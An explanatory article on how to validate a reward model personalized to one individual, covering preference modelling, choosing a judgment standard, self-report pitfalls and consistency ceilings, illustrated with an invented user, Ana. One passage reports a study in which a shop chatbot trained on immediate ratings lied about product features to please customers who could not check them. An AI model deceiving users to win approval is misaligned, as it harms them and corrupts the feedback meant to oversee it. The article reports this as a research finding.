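# How to validate an alignment target defined for a single person

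## What an alignment target for one person is, and what validating it involves

An AI system's alignment target is whatever the people responsible for the system want it to be aligned to. Usually they collect judgments from many people and train the system towards what those people prefer overall. The target can also be one person's judgment of what the system should do. For example, a user whose assistant drafts her letters has little reason to want them written to the average person's taste.

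Nobody can write such a judgment down in full, so developers approximate it with a reward model, which gives higher scores to preferred responses. They use the scores to train the system or to choose among several of its responses. A general reward model is fitted to many people's pooled preferences and holds no information about the individual. A personal reward model is fitted or conditioned to predict one named person's preferences. Validating it means finding out whether its scores agree closely enough, for the intended use, with that person's judgment of responses they have not yet seen. Developers can send a doubtful case to more raters when the target is a population, but here only one person has the authority to settle it, and that person is inconsistent, short of time and liable to change.

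### From comparisons to scores

The raw data are comparisons, in which the person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. People often cannot say why they prefer one response, as Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. Comparisons reveal these criteria without the person having to state them.

A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, connects scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that the person picks A is

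P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each option a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%, two points to 88%, and three points to 95%. To fit the model, the developer adjusts it until it assigns high probability to the choices the person made. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.13 for a choice to which the model gave 88% and 2.13 for one to which it gave 12%, so confident mistakes add the largest penalties.

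The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. It also treats choice as partly random, so when two responses score one point apart, even a perfect copy of the person's own scores would mispredict about 27 choices in 100.

The usual test counts every choice a person makes as correct, including any they would take back the next day. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) represent each choice as the sign of the difference in reward between the two options, with no allowance for error. They grade a model by pairwise accuracy, which is the share of held-back comparisons in which it ranks the person's choice higher.

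In a general reward model, the same formula describes the average opinion of the raters. Barreto and colleagues illustrate the problem with averaging using a subjective question on which 51% of users prefer one response and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's response leaves 49% of users unhappy. If it gives each response in proportion to its support, everybody is unhappy about half the time. A system that responds according to who is asking can satisfy every user if their preferences are firm.

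### Fitting the model to one person

The most direct method is to train a separate model on each person's data. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, did this by adding a small set of trainable weights per user to a shared language model, so even a "separate" model starts from material that other people produced. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, argue that user-specific parameters trained from scratch on a handful of comparisons will overfit, reproducing the accidents of those comparisons and predicting new ones badly. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe the choice as one between bias and variance. Pooling people's data biases the model against anyone unusual, while training a model for each person leaves each one with little data and an unstable fit.

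A compromise is to share most of the model and leave a few numbers for the person. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn a set of basic scoring functions from everybody's comparisons and give each user a set of weights over them:

r(response, for this person) = w1 × score1(response) + … + wB × scoreB(response)

For a new person, the basic scores stay frozen and only the B weights need fitting. Barreto and colleagues use the same construction, with learned "reward features" as the basic scores. Cai and colleagues also improve the common weights from which fitting starts. Their procedure adapts these weights to part of a user's comparisons, checks the result on the rest, and adjusts the starting weights to improve the next adaptation.

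No choice of weights can express what the basic scores leave out, and the rules for the weights add further limits. *LoRe* requires weights to be zero or positive. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a single basic score, this rule makes it impossible to represent a user who dislikes what another user likes. The paper's own version allows negative weights and splits the weights into a part common to the population and a personal remainder. But personal parameters can fail to improve a model's predictions. On two large sets of real preferences, the researchers found no reliable gain in accuracy from the personal remainder, although the method did recover personal preferences that they had planted in test data.

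The remaining approach puts information about the person in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In *SynthesizeMe*, a language model generates possible reasons for each of the user's choices and keeps those that led it to the right prediction. It uses these to write a short profile of the user, then selects the most helpful past comparisons as examples. In *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the model also derives a weighted scoring rubric for each situation, since the same person may want brevity while driving and a more expressive answer in casual conversation. The system can also average in ratings inferred from similar users, which may make the score more stable but means that it partly reflects other people's preferences.

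A written profile has the advantage that the person can read it and object. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) names two drawbacks: a long history loses detail when it is condensed to fit the prompt, and prompts steer surface behaviour more easily than the underlying reasoning.

### Three things that can fail

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. Validity is the degree to which it measures what its users think it measures. A reward model that always prefers the longer response is perfectly reliable, but useless for a person who does not care about length. Validity, however, requires some reliability. If a person's choices were random, no model could validly predict them, because there would be nothing stable to predict.

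For a personal target, these questions arise separately for the person's judgments, the model of those judgments, and the behaviour of an assistant steered by that model.

The judgments can be unreliable because the person was tired or chose for reasons they would not defend. A choice alone also doesn't show the reasons for it. Ryan and colleagues note that one cannot tell from it whether the person chose a response for its content or its presentation.

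The model can fit its training data very well and still fail on new comparisons. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted *LoRe* to a sample from Community Alignment, a preference dataset with participants from five countries, it correctly ranked 99.5% of the training comparisons but only 61% of the held-out ones.

An assistant can behave poorly even when its reward model looks good on average. Zhang and He had an assistant write up to 30 candidate responses and let a reward model pick the best, using word overlap with the user's own writing as a stand-in for the user's true preference. On product reviews, the per-user reward models had a slightly higher average correlation with this stand-in than a model trained on everyone (0.43 against 0.40), but they picked worse responses. For a quarter of the users, the personal model gave nearly the same score to every response, so it had no useful basis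 for choosing. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) reports a similar problem when the reward model guides the text piece by piece as the assistant writes it. Accuracy at ranking finished responses poorly predicted which model would produce personalized behaviour.

Researchers who work from stored datasets have trouble checking this last link. Bose and colleagues observe that the users in such a dataset are no longer there to judge newly generated responses, so evaluators fall back on language models as judges. Validation for one person has the advantage that the person is available, if only for a few hours, to judge what the assistant does.

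### One person as the whole population

Psychology calls the two kinds of question involved nomothetic and idiographic. Nomothetic research looks for regularities that hold across many individuals, and idiographic research describes or measures one individual in that individual's own terms. The philosopher Wilhelm Windelband introduced both words, meaning them as two views of the same subject matter. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* (Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues, 2020) reports that the intensive study of individuals was the most popular scientific approach at the end of the 19th century, and that researchers thought it necessary for finding general laws. Early in the 20th century, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher supplied statistics for group averages, which suit questions about a whole group, such as the yield of a field, rather than about one member of it. "Nomothetic" then came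 to mean what is true on average.

Group results are less suited to an individual patient. People with mood disorders have higher levels of the hormone cortisol on average, but a study that followed 30 people individually found that the relationship between mood and cortisol differed widely from person to person. Zuidersma and colleagues give the formal condition for applying a group result to an individual, which statisticians call ergodicity. The averages, variances and correlations must be the same for everyone, and they must not change over time. People's preferences about AI responses plausibly fail both requirements.

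Two research designs grew out of the idiographic side. A single-case design is a planned series of repeated measurements on one person in which conditions change at set times. It comes from experimental psychology and the analysis of behaviour, the field of B. F. Skinner, who preferred studying one rat at length to studying a thousand rats for an hour each. An n-of-1 trial is a randomized experiment in which one person receives each of two or more conditions several times. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* traces the practice to a comparison of sleeping drugs given on many nights to inmates of an asylum in Kalamazoo, and the name to Gordon Guyatt, David Sackett and others at McMaster University in the 1980s. De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues (2025) recount in *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* that Lancelot Hogben and Max Sim had presented the idea to physicians in 1953,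 but it had no effective advocate until Guyatt took it up thirty years later.

Both designs draw their sample from a "population of one", which Daza (2026), in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*, describes as all the periods in which someone could observe a person under the conditions of interest. For a personal reward model, the corresponding population is all the comparisons the person might face, and the sample is the comparisons they have made. Statistical power then depends on the number of judgments, not the number of people. Fatigue or the time of day can confound a result within one person, but sex or nationality cannot, because it does not vary within that person.

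Methods borrowed from drug trials only partly apply to a personal reward model. Researchers testing a sleeping drug can count the hours a patient sleeps. With a personal reward model, the person's own judgments are both the measurement and the standard, so nobody can correct them using an independent measure.

### Why a pooled test set hides the difficulty

Most published tests of personalized reward models average over many people, which removes several problems that fully affect a test of a single person's model.

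Careless choices are the simplest case. Suppose 25 raters all prefer the same one of two responses, but each independently picks the other by mistake 20% of the time. The majority will be wrong about 4 times in 10,000. One person with the same error rate who sees the comparison once will be wrong 2,000 times in 10,000, because there are no other raters to outvote the mistake.

Luck in the test score behaves the same way. PRISM is a dataset of feedback on value-laden prompts from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Eldagla and colleagues tested on 15,754 held-back comparisons from 1,029 of them, with a median of 15 per person. If a model's true accuracy were 70% for each of these people, the score of someone with 15 comparisons would typically miss the truth by about 12 percentage points by chance alone. Some scores would be too high and others too low, so the pooled score would miss by only about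 0.4 points (somewhat more in practice, since comparisons from one conversation resemble each other). The pooled score is therefore precise even though each person's score is close to worthless on its own. Careless choices still lower the pooled accuracy, but pooling reduces the uncertainty about it.

When a model consistently fits some people badly, its errors for them do not cancel out, but the average across users hides them. A model can average 70% accuracy by being right 70% of the time for everyone, or by being right 90% of the time for half the users and 50% of the time for the rest. In the second case, a person who wants to rely on their own model needs to know which half they are in.

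Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how much a model's error on its training data can differ from its error in the whole population. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each one comes from a new rater, because more comparisons from the same rater can't average out differences between raters. The advice to recruit more raters, though sound for a population, reverses when the target is one person, because differences between raters no longer matter and only more judgments from that person help.

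### Ana's 200 comparisons

Ana, an invented user, wants an assistant whose responses suit her own judgment. She can give 200 comparisons in four weeks, about seven a day. Of these, 110 go to fitting a personal reward model and 50 to testing it. The remaining 40 repeat 40 of the 50 test items, so she judges 160 different items.

This is a fair amount by the standards of the field. In Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, the median person supplied 7 comparisons in the part drawn from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors judge two anonymous models, and 22 in the part drawn from PRISM. But the amount is still small for a test, because with 50 test comparisons and a true accuracy of 70%, chance typically moves the score by 6 or 7 percentage points.

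Ana first decides whether the standard is her quick picks or the verdicts she would reach after thinking, because every later number refers to that choice. She then uses her repeated comparisons to calculate her repeat agreement, the share she decides the same way again, and from that estimates the highest accuracy any model could be expected to reach. She compares the model's score on the 50 test items with that ceiling, and she can trust the score only if nothing from those items leaked into the fitting. Published benchmarks help her judge whether the score is plausible. Comparing the personal model with a general reward model, and with models fitted to other people, shows whether it has captured anything about Ana in particular.

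The next step is to test what the assistant does when the model steers it. Ana then compares the personalized assistant with an ordinary one in a randomized, blinded trial. Because her time is limited, a simulated judge, which is a language model asked to judge as she would, can supplement her judgments once someone has checked it against her real choices. Some months later, she judges a new set of comparisons, because her preferences may have changed while the model stayed the same.

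## Choosing which of the person's judgments to test against

A test of a personal reward model needs a set of right answers, and one person can supply several sets that disagree. Ana could use her first reactions, her considered verdicts, a list of her criteria, her old letters, her edits to the assistant's drafts, or her regrets about the drafts she sent. All six are evidence of her judgment, but they capture different things and take different amounts of her time.

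| Standard | What it captures | What it costs Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Quick choice | Her first reaction to a pair of responses | A minute or less per pair |
| Choice after reflection | Her verdict once she has read closely, checked facts or used the response | Several minutes per pair, sometimes days of waiting |
| Written criteria | The reasons she can put into words | An hour or so at the start, then revisions |
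| Her own writing | What she produces without help | Almost nothing if the texts exist |
| Edits | What she thought worth changing in a draft | Little beyond work she would do anyway |
| Later regret | Whether she stands by the result after living with it | A long wait, for very few cases |

### When a quick choice and a considered one disagree

A client owes Ana money, so she asks the assistant for a reminder letter and gets two drafts. Letter A is three warm paragraphs, and letter B is four curt lines with the amount and the due date. Ana picks A at a glance because B sounds cold. The next morning, she rereads A before sending it and finds that it offers the client two extra weeks, which she never meant to give, so she now prefers B. A reward model that scores A higher agrees with her quick choice but not with her considered one.

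A few such cases can change a test's result. If Ana's quick and considered choices differ on 10 of 50 test items, a model that matches 80% of her quick choices could match anywhere from 60% to 100% of her considered ones, depending on which quick choices it misses.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, recorded such reversals in ordinary use. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with chatbots, and asked again when a related email suggested that they might have acted on the advice. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed for 40 of these and fell for 32. One participant had confidently described a workplace policy to colleagues based on what ChatGPT said, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. Another raised a rating after reading several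 papers on the topic. The sample is very small, though, and the fall in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Changes on the other four dimensions were not significant. The repeated questions also made one participant more wary of chatbots' flattery, so the measurement itself may have caused part of the change.

Quick choices become more of a problem once a developer trains the assistant on them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a shop in which the chatbot could see every product's features and the customer could not. The chatbot was trained on ratings that customers gave straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose during training, but the customers' real benefit, based on the price they paid and whether the product met their requirement, fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had a screen resolution that neither had.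 Language models played the customers, but people who rate a promise before they can check it would create the same incentive. Showing the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating gave better results. Ana can do something similar by asking, before she chooses, what each letter would commit her to.

### How the other standards mislead

Writing criteria down first might protect Ana from hasty choices, but people revise their criteria as they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift and compares it to instructors updating a marking scheme as they meet common errors. As *RubricCraft* (2026) summarizes the finding, some criteria exist only in relation to the outputs a person has seen. Ana probably wouldn't think to write "never offer extra time" until an assistant offered it. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much of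 this change is genuine and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs in front of people. If Ana has discovered something she cares about, she should regrade the earlier items, but a rule she wrote in irritation at one bad draft may fit the next hundred badly.

When the test uses Ana's own writing, the usual method is to score the assistant's text by its similarity to what she wrote. According to *Comparative Personalization for Multi-document Summarization* (2025), most earlier work on personalized text generation did this. The Pref-LaMP benchmark also relies on users' own texts. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) objects that such scores cannot account for several valid personal responses to one request. Letter B might suit Ana perfectly but share few words with the letter she would have written. She may even want an assistant because she dislikes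 her own letters.

Edits look like a more direct record of a person's judgments. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that they arise naturally in writing and coding assistants, because users typically fix responses they find unsatisfactory. But an edit can also add something the assistant had no way of knowing. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 medical encounters for which an AI product had drafted notes. They estimate that over 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one addition or change that the model's inputs did not support, such as a detail from an unrecorded conversation. Such an edit isn't evidence that the clinician disliked the draft's style or judgment.

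They also separate edits that most clinicians would want from those that reflect personal taste, such as a preference for bullet points, and remove the personal ones before training because they are building a system for everybody. But Ana should take particular care to keep the personal edits. She also can't count an unedited draft as approved. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected.

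Ana's regret may carry the most authority because she has by then seen what the letter did, but regret is very rare in the record. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs, such as expressions of regret, that users had acted against their own values on its advice, and found them in 0.018% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. At the recorded rate, someone who has ten conversations a day would produce about one case every year and a half. Regret also depends on both luck and the quality of the response. Ana might regret a sensible letter because it reached a client on a bad day.

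### Scales that the person defines

Clinical psychologists have long needed to measure things that only the individual patient can describe. Their idiographic instruments let the patient choose the items and then score them.

Goal Attainment Scaling, from 1968, starts with the person's goals. For each goal, somebody describes five possible outcomes, from −2 (much worse than expected) through 0 (as expected) to +2 (much better), as *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling* explains. *Goal Attainment Scaling in Patients With Burning Mouth Syndrome* gives the standard formula for combining them, where x is the level reached on a goal and w is the goal's weight:

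T = 50 + 10 × Σ(w·x) / √(0.7 × Σw² + 0.3 × (Σw)²)

A score of 50 means the goals came out as expected on average. If Ana sets three equally important goals and the assistant reaches +1, +1 and 0, it scores 50 + 20/2.19, or about 59. Critics object that the scoring is subjective, that people can set goals that are too easy, and that the formula treats the steps between levels as equal when they may not be. *An Intervention for Sensory Difficulties in Children with Autism* cites reliability coefficients of 0.98 for how measurable the goals were and 0.77 for their difficulty, where 1 is perfect. Difficulty is the weak point for Ana too, because an assistant can score well if her goals are too easy.

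A repertory grid is a way to find out which distinctions a person makes. In *Change in self-construal*, women in a psychiatric mother-and-baby unit compared three roles at a time, such as "ideal self" and "friend I know who is a mother", saying how two were alike and how the third differed. Each answer became a two-ended scale on which they rated all ten roles. Ana could do this with letters, and might say that two "get to the point" while the third "circles around it". Smith (2000), in *The Reliability and Validity of Structural Measures Derived from Repertory Grids*, interviewed 20 primary school teachers three times over a year. A measure of how each teacher's distinctions related to one another had a stability of 0.77 over that year. Critics object that a two- or three-word label cannot convey everything the person means by it.

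The Personal Questionnaire is the easiest to adapt. M. B. Shapiro developed it in 1961 to follow changes in one patient's difficulties. Elliott, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Psychometrics of the Personal Questionnaire*, studied a simplified version that takes about 30 minutes to construct and usually under a minute to fill in. Ana could build one for her assistant like this:

1. She reads a dozen of the assistant's responses, none of them from her test set, and writes down whatever bothers her in her own words.
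2. A helper asks about areas she may have missed. Therapists ask about symptoms, mood, specific performance, relationships and self-esteem. For an assistant, the helper can borrow topics from Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, who asked 51 people how they judge AI models. Correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and fit with their workflow (41%) were the most common answers.
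3. Together they split statements that contain two complaints, reword the vague ones and drop duplicates, until about ten remain.
4. Ana ranks the statements by importance.
5. For each response, she rates how much each problem bothers her, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (the maximum possible). The average is the response's score, and lower is better.

Here are her ratings of the two reminder letters on her five most important statements:

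| Ana's statement | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| It commits me to something I did not offer | 7 | 1 |
| It leaves out a fact the reader needs | 3 | 2 |
| It is longer than the matter deserves | 5 | 1 |
| It sounds colder than I want to sound | 1 | 5 |
| It uses phrases I would never use | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.2 |

Letter B has the better average rating, and the individual ratings help explain why Ana changed her mind. Letter A is better only on coldness, which she noticed at a glance. But an average can also mislead, because good ratings elsewhere could outweigh an unauthorized promise. If one such promise is enough for Ana to reject a letter, she should write that down as a separate rule.

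Elliott and colleagues pooled five samples of therapy clients. Ratings of different items tended to rise and fall together, with an average Cronbach's alpha (a measure of this consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1) of 0.80. Scores from two occasions before therapy correlated moderately, at 0.57. Elliott and colleagues recommend 1.67 points as the smallest change to treat as reliable. Ana's gap of 1.8 points would just exceed this threshold, but it comes from people rating their distress over time, so she would need to work out her own from repeated ratings of letters.

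Older criticisms of such instruments are that many studies did not say how they elicited the items or calculated the scores, and that there was little evidence of validity. In a small survey of therapists, 48% named focusing too much on the client's point of view as a risk. That risk matters little for an alignment target that consists of one person's point of view.

Alpha may also be the wrong statistic for Ana's list. *Reliability and Validity Issues Related to Interactive Tailored Patient Assessments* (Ruland, Bakken and Røislien, 2007) distinguishes items that reflect one underlying quality from items that jointly define what someone is measuring. Ana's complaints are the second kind, so coldness and false promises need not rise together. Repeating the ratings is a better check, provided her view has not changed in between.

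We can also check whether the list is recognizably Ana's. Evans, Carlyle and Paz (2023), in *Rigorous idiography*, recommend the "method of derangements", in which somebody tries to match anonymous descriptions to the people they came from. With five people and five lists, random guessing has a 1 in 120 chance of matching them all correctly.

### Asking the person to confirm or explain a choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason for caution about relying on Ana to confirm and explain her choices. Fifty paid participants from the recruitment site Prolific each saw 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each. After each of ten choices, Wu showed the participant a single response on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. The page had no A or B label and left out the other response. On four of the ten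 pages, Wu had secretly substituted the response that the participant had rejected.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 182 (91%). Of the 50 people, 39 missed all four of theirs. Wu's 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 86% to 94%, which is probably too narrow because it treats each person's four swaps as independent.

The reasons that participants gave are more mixed than the 91% suggests. Language models, with manual checks, classified each one by the response it seemed to describe:

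| Reason given after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| Described the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped-in response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to trace to either | 71 | 35.5% |

About a fifth of the reasons clearly defended the rejected response. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. The page then showed an answer that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Some participants who said nothing may also have noticed the swap but been reluctant to object. Nine people never reported a swap during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

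Showing Ana one response and asking "Is this the one you preferred?" is therefore a poor check. Her explanation is a poor check too, because the reasons people gave after undetected swaps matched genuine ones in length and timing. Wu recounts a 1977 experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed people four identical pairs of stockings. People favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, and explained their choice by differences that did not exist. A false confirmation could also change what Ana prefers, since in earlier research swapped choices between faces carried over into people's later choices. It is safer to show her both responses again, with her earlier choice hidden, and let her choose again.

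People could have preferences about AI responses and still produce these results. Participants were judging unfamiliar text they had no use for, and their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many pairs may have been close calls. People seem to notice more when they already hold a view. Wu cites detection rates of 33% to 50% for moral and political attitudes, against 13% for faces. Ana has to sign her letters, so she would probably notice more often than Wu's participants did, but no one in the experiment judged responses to their own requests.

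### Can one person's judgment be wrong?

Someone might object that if Ana is the only authority on what she prefers, then whatever she picks is right by definition, and there is nothing to validate.

The survey *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025) notes that only the target user can accurately tell whether a text fits their preferences. If Ana likes curt letters, no panel of experts can overrule her. But the model could still predict her choices badly, even if those choices were infallible. The test data also consist of her clicks, which may not reflect the preferences she has authority over.

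A click may not reflect a preference. Ana may press the wrong button, or she may have no view and answer only because the page requires it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that people can consistently misunderstand the question. If Ana takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the developer meant "emotionally supportive", her answers will be consistent, but the developer will still be measuring the wrong thing. She can also misread a response, as she did when she mistook letter A for a plain reminder. Her authority over her own tastes does not make that belief about the letter true. Finally, she can disown a judgment later, like the participant who had vouched for the outdated policy.

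Ana's second verdict on letter A carries more weight than her first because she had learned a fact about the letter that would have changed her first choice, not simply because it came later. If only her mood had changed, neither verdict would correct the other. A lasting change in her taste would not make the first verdict a mistake either, but it would make her old standard out of date.

It also doesn't matter much if Ana forms a preference on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They worry more about choices that vary with things a model should not learn, such as the order of the responses. The tester's job is to find where Ana's judgments conflict and ask her which one she stands by.

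### A rule for fixing the standard

Ana should choose her standard before anyone calculates a score. Otherwise she or the developer can try several and keep whichever gives the highest score. With 50 test items and a true accuracy of 70%, taking the better of two independent scores adds nearly 4 percentage points on average by luck alone. Two scores on the same items would be correlated, so the gain would be smaller. Researchers who use Goal Attainment Scaling take a similar precaution. In *Goal Attainment Among Older Adults With Ischemic Heart Disease*, each participant set a goal before randomization. *A systematic review to investigate the measurement properties of goal attainment scaling* included only studies that had set the goals before the intervention.

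The rule is to test against the judgment Ana would rely on when the response takes effect, with the information she would have then. A letter takes effect when she sends it, so the standard is the choice she makes after reading both versions in full. For a list of ideas she will skim and mostly discard, a quick choice would be the better standard.

If a quick choice takes one minute and a considered one takes four, Ana could make quick choices for the 110 fitting comparisons and considered ones for the 50 test items and 40 repeats. This would take a little under eight hours, compared with more than 13 if she considered all 200. But a low score could then come from either the model's errors or differences between her quick and considered choices.

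Before the first test comparison, she writes down and dates four things:

- The exact question, such as "Which of these two letters would I send?"
- The conditions: both letters in view, in random order, with time to check facts.
- Whether slight preferences count. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested models only on strong ones, because after three days people repeated 73.9% of their strong choices and 58.6% of their slight ones. Leaving out the slight ones makes the test cleaner, but it then covers fewer of Ana's real decisions.
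- What allows her to reopen an item. A fact about the response that she had overlooked is a good reason, if she looks for such facts in every item and not only where the model disagreed with her.

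## Measuring how consistently the person judges

Now that Ana has fixed her standard, she needs to know how often she would make the same choices again. If she reverses herself on one comparison in five, even a model that predicted her real preferences perfectly would mispredict some of her choices. She can estimate how many from her repeat agreement, the share of comparisons she decides the same way when she sees them again.

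### Running the repeats

Ana judges her 50 test items in the first two weeks and repeats 40 of them in the last two, each at least a week after she first saw it. Her fitting comparisons run through all four weeks, so she judges some of them between the two showings of a test item. When an item repeats, she sees both responses again but not her earlier choice.

She shouldn't see the reward model's scores either. *Is seeing believing?*, an early paper on recommender systems (software that suggests films or products based on people's ratings), warns that these systems probably affect the opinions they collect. If Ana knew which letter had the higher score, her choice might shift towards it, and the model would look more accurate than it is.

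A program should draw the 40 repeats at random. If Ana chose the items she remembered as difficult, her agreement with her earlier answers would come out too low. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes two annotators who scored 250 texts a second time, including some on which their first scores had differed by more than 50 points. The more they had disagreed at first, the more their scores changed. Chance alone would produce some of this change, because an unusually high or low score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

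Four checks look for different faults:

| Check | What Ana sees | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed repeat | The same prompt and responses, a week or more later | Choices with no stable preference behind them |
| Reversed order | The same responses with left and right swapped | A habit of choosing one side |
| Reworded prompt | The same responses under a differently worded request with the same meaning | Choices that depend on the wording |
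| Identical pair | One response shown on both sides | Inattention or a side habit |

All 40 repeats should use the reversed order, so that someone who always clicks the left response never agrees with herself, rather than agreeing 100% of the time. When Ana changes her mind on a reversed item, she has picked the same side twice, so her disagreements can also reveal a habit of favouring one side. Careless errors should fall about equally on both sides. If she changed her mind on eight items and had picked the left side every time, a habit would be the likely explanation, since chance would put all eight on one side less than 1% of the time. A split of five and three would not show whether she had a habit. For spoken responses, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) warns that either-or choices are especially prone to recency, a pull towards whatever people heard last, because researchers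 cannot correct such choices for order afterwards.

Ana can add six reworded prompts and four identical pairs to her 200 comparisons, which takes about half an hour. Ten checks are too few to estimate a failure rate, but she can investigate each failure. If the page offers a "no difference" button, an identical pair tests whether she is reading. If the page forces a choice, the pair shows which side she clicks by default.

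Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used several of these checks with eight people who rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. Each person rated three pairs a second time, in reversed order and at least 12 items later, and also rated two pairs of identical responses. On the repeats, people gave the same overall rating 16 times out of 24 and never moved by more than one point. By comparison, two different people came within one point of each other 78% of the time. People gave identical responses the maximum similarity rating in 46 of 48 cases. The results are reassuring about the group, but three repeats give very little evidence about any one person. People may also remember their earlier answers after a gap of only 12 items.

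Memory inflates repeat agreement. If Ana remembers a share m of her answers and simply gives them again, then

measured agreement = m + (1 − m) × real agreement

If real agreement is 70% and the person remembers a third of the answers, measured agreement would be 80%. Waiting longer before repeating the questions helps, as does putting other items in between. In an experiment for *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) showed people ten film and television trailers but recorded ratings for only five, using the others to interfere with memory.

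But if the delay is too long, Ana's preferences may change, and the change will look like inconsistency. A gap of one to three weeks is a compromise between that risk and the risk that she remembers her first answers. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story, then do it again months later. The reader cut the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently in all three myths. We can't tell from one reader how common this is, but it shows that someone can be consistent on one question about a text and inconsistent on another. Ana may likewise be consistent about length but not about tone.

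### From repeat agreement to a ceiling

Suppose Ana has a settled preference on every item, and each of her judgments matches it with the same probability p. If the two judgments are independent, they agree when both match the preference or both miss it, so her repeat agreement a is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

A perfect model always predicts the settled preference, so it matches any single judgment with probability p. That makes p Ana's consistency ceiling, the highest pairwise accuracy we could expect from any model. She decides 32 of her 40 repeats the same way, so a = 0.80 and p = (1 + √0.6) / 2, or 88.7%. The ceiling is higher than her repeat agreement because a repeat compares two of her judgments, either of which may differ from her settled preference, while a test of the model uses only one.

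The formula is a version of an older result from classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error. As *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) states it, the correlation between an observed score and the true score equals the square root of the test's reliability. If we code Ana's choices as +1 for left and −1 for right, and she prefers each side equally often, the correlation between her two rounds is 2a − 1, or 0.60. The correlation between her choices and her settled preferences is the square root of that, 0.77, which means they match 88.7% of the time. The same paper lowers the ceiling further when the model's own predictions vary. Ana needs that correction only if her reward model can give different scores when she runs it twice, as a language model that writes out its reasoning may.

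In practice, some pairs are easier to decide than others. For each item, let d = 2p − 1, so that d is 0 when Ana is tossing a coin and 1 when she is certain. Then

ceiling = (1 + average of d) / 2

a = (1 + average of d²) / 2

Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the ceiling is at least a. The average of d can't exceed the square root of the average of d², so the ceiling is at most the formula's answer. Ana's ceiling therefore lies between 80% and 88.7%.

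The lower limit applies when every item is either certain or a coin-flip. Suppose half of Ana's items are certain and half are coin-flips. She repeats all of her answers on the certain items and, on average, half of her answers on the coin-flips, so her agreement is 75%. A perfect model would match her answers at the same rates, so the ceiling is also 75%. The formula would give 85.4%.

| Repeat agreement | Ceiling if items are certain or coin-flips | Ceiling if all items are equally hard |
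|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72.4% |
| 70% | 70% | 81.6% |
| 75% | 75% | 85.4% |
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% |

Showing Ana the items a third time would not reveal where she falls within the range, because with a repeat agreement of 80%, she would give the same answer all three times on 70% of items in both extreme cases. With a fourth showing, she would give the same answer every time on 62% of items in one case and 65% in the other, a difference too small to detect with 40 items. It is more realistic to report the whole range.

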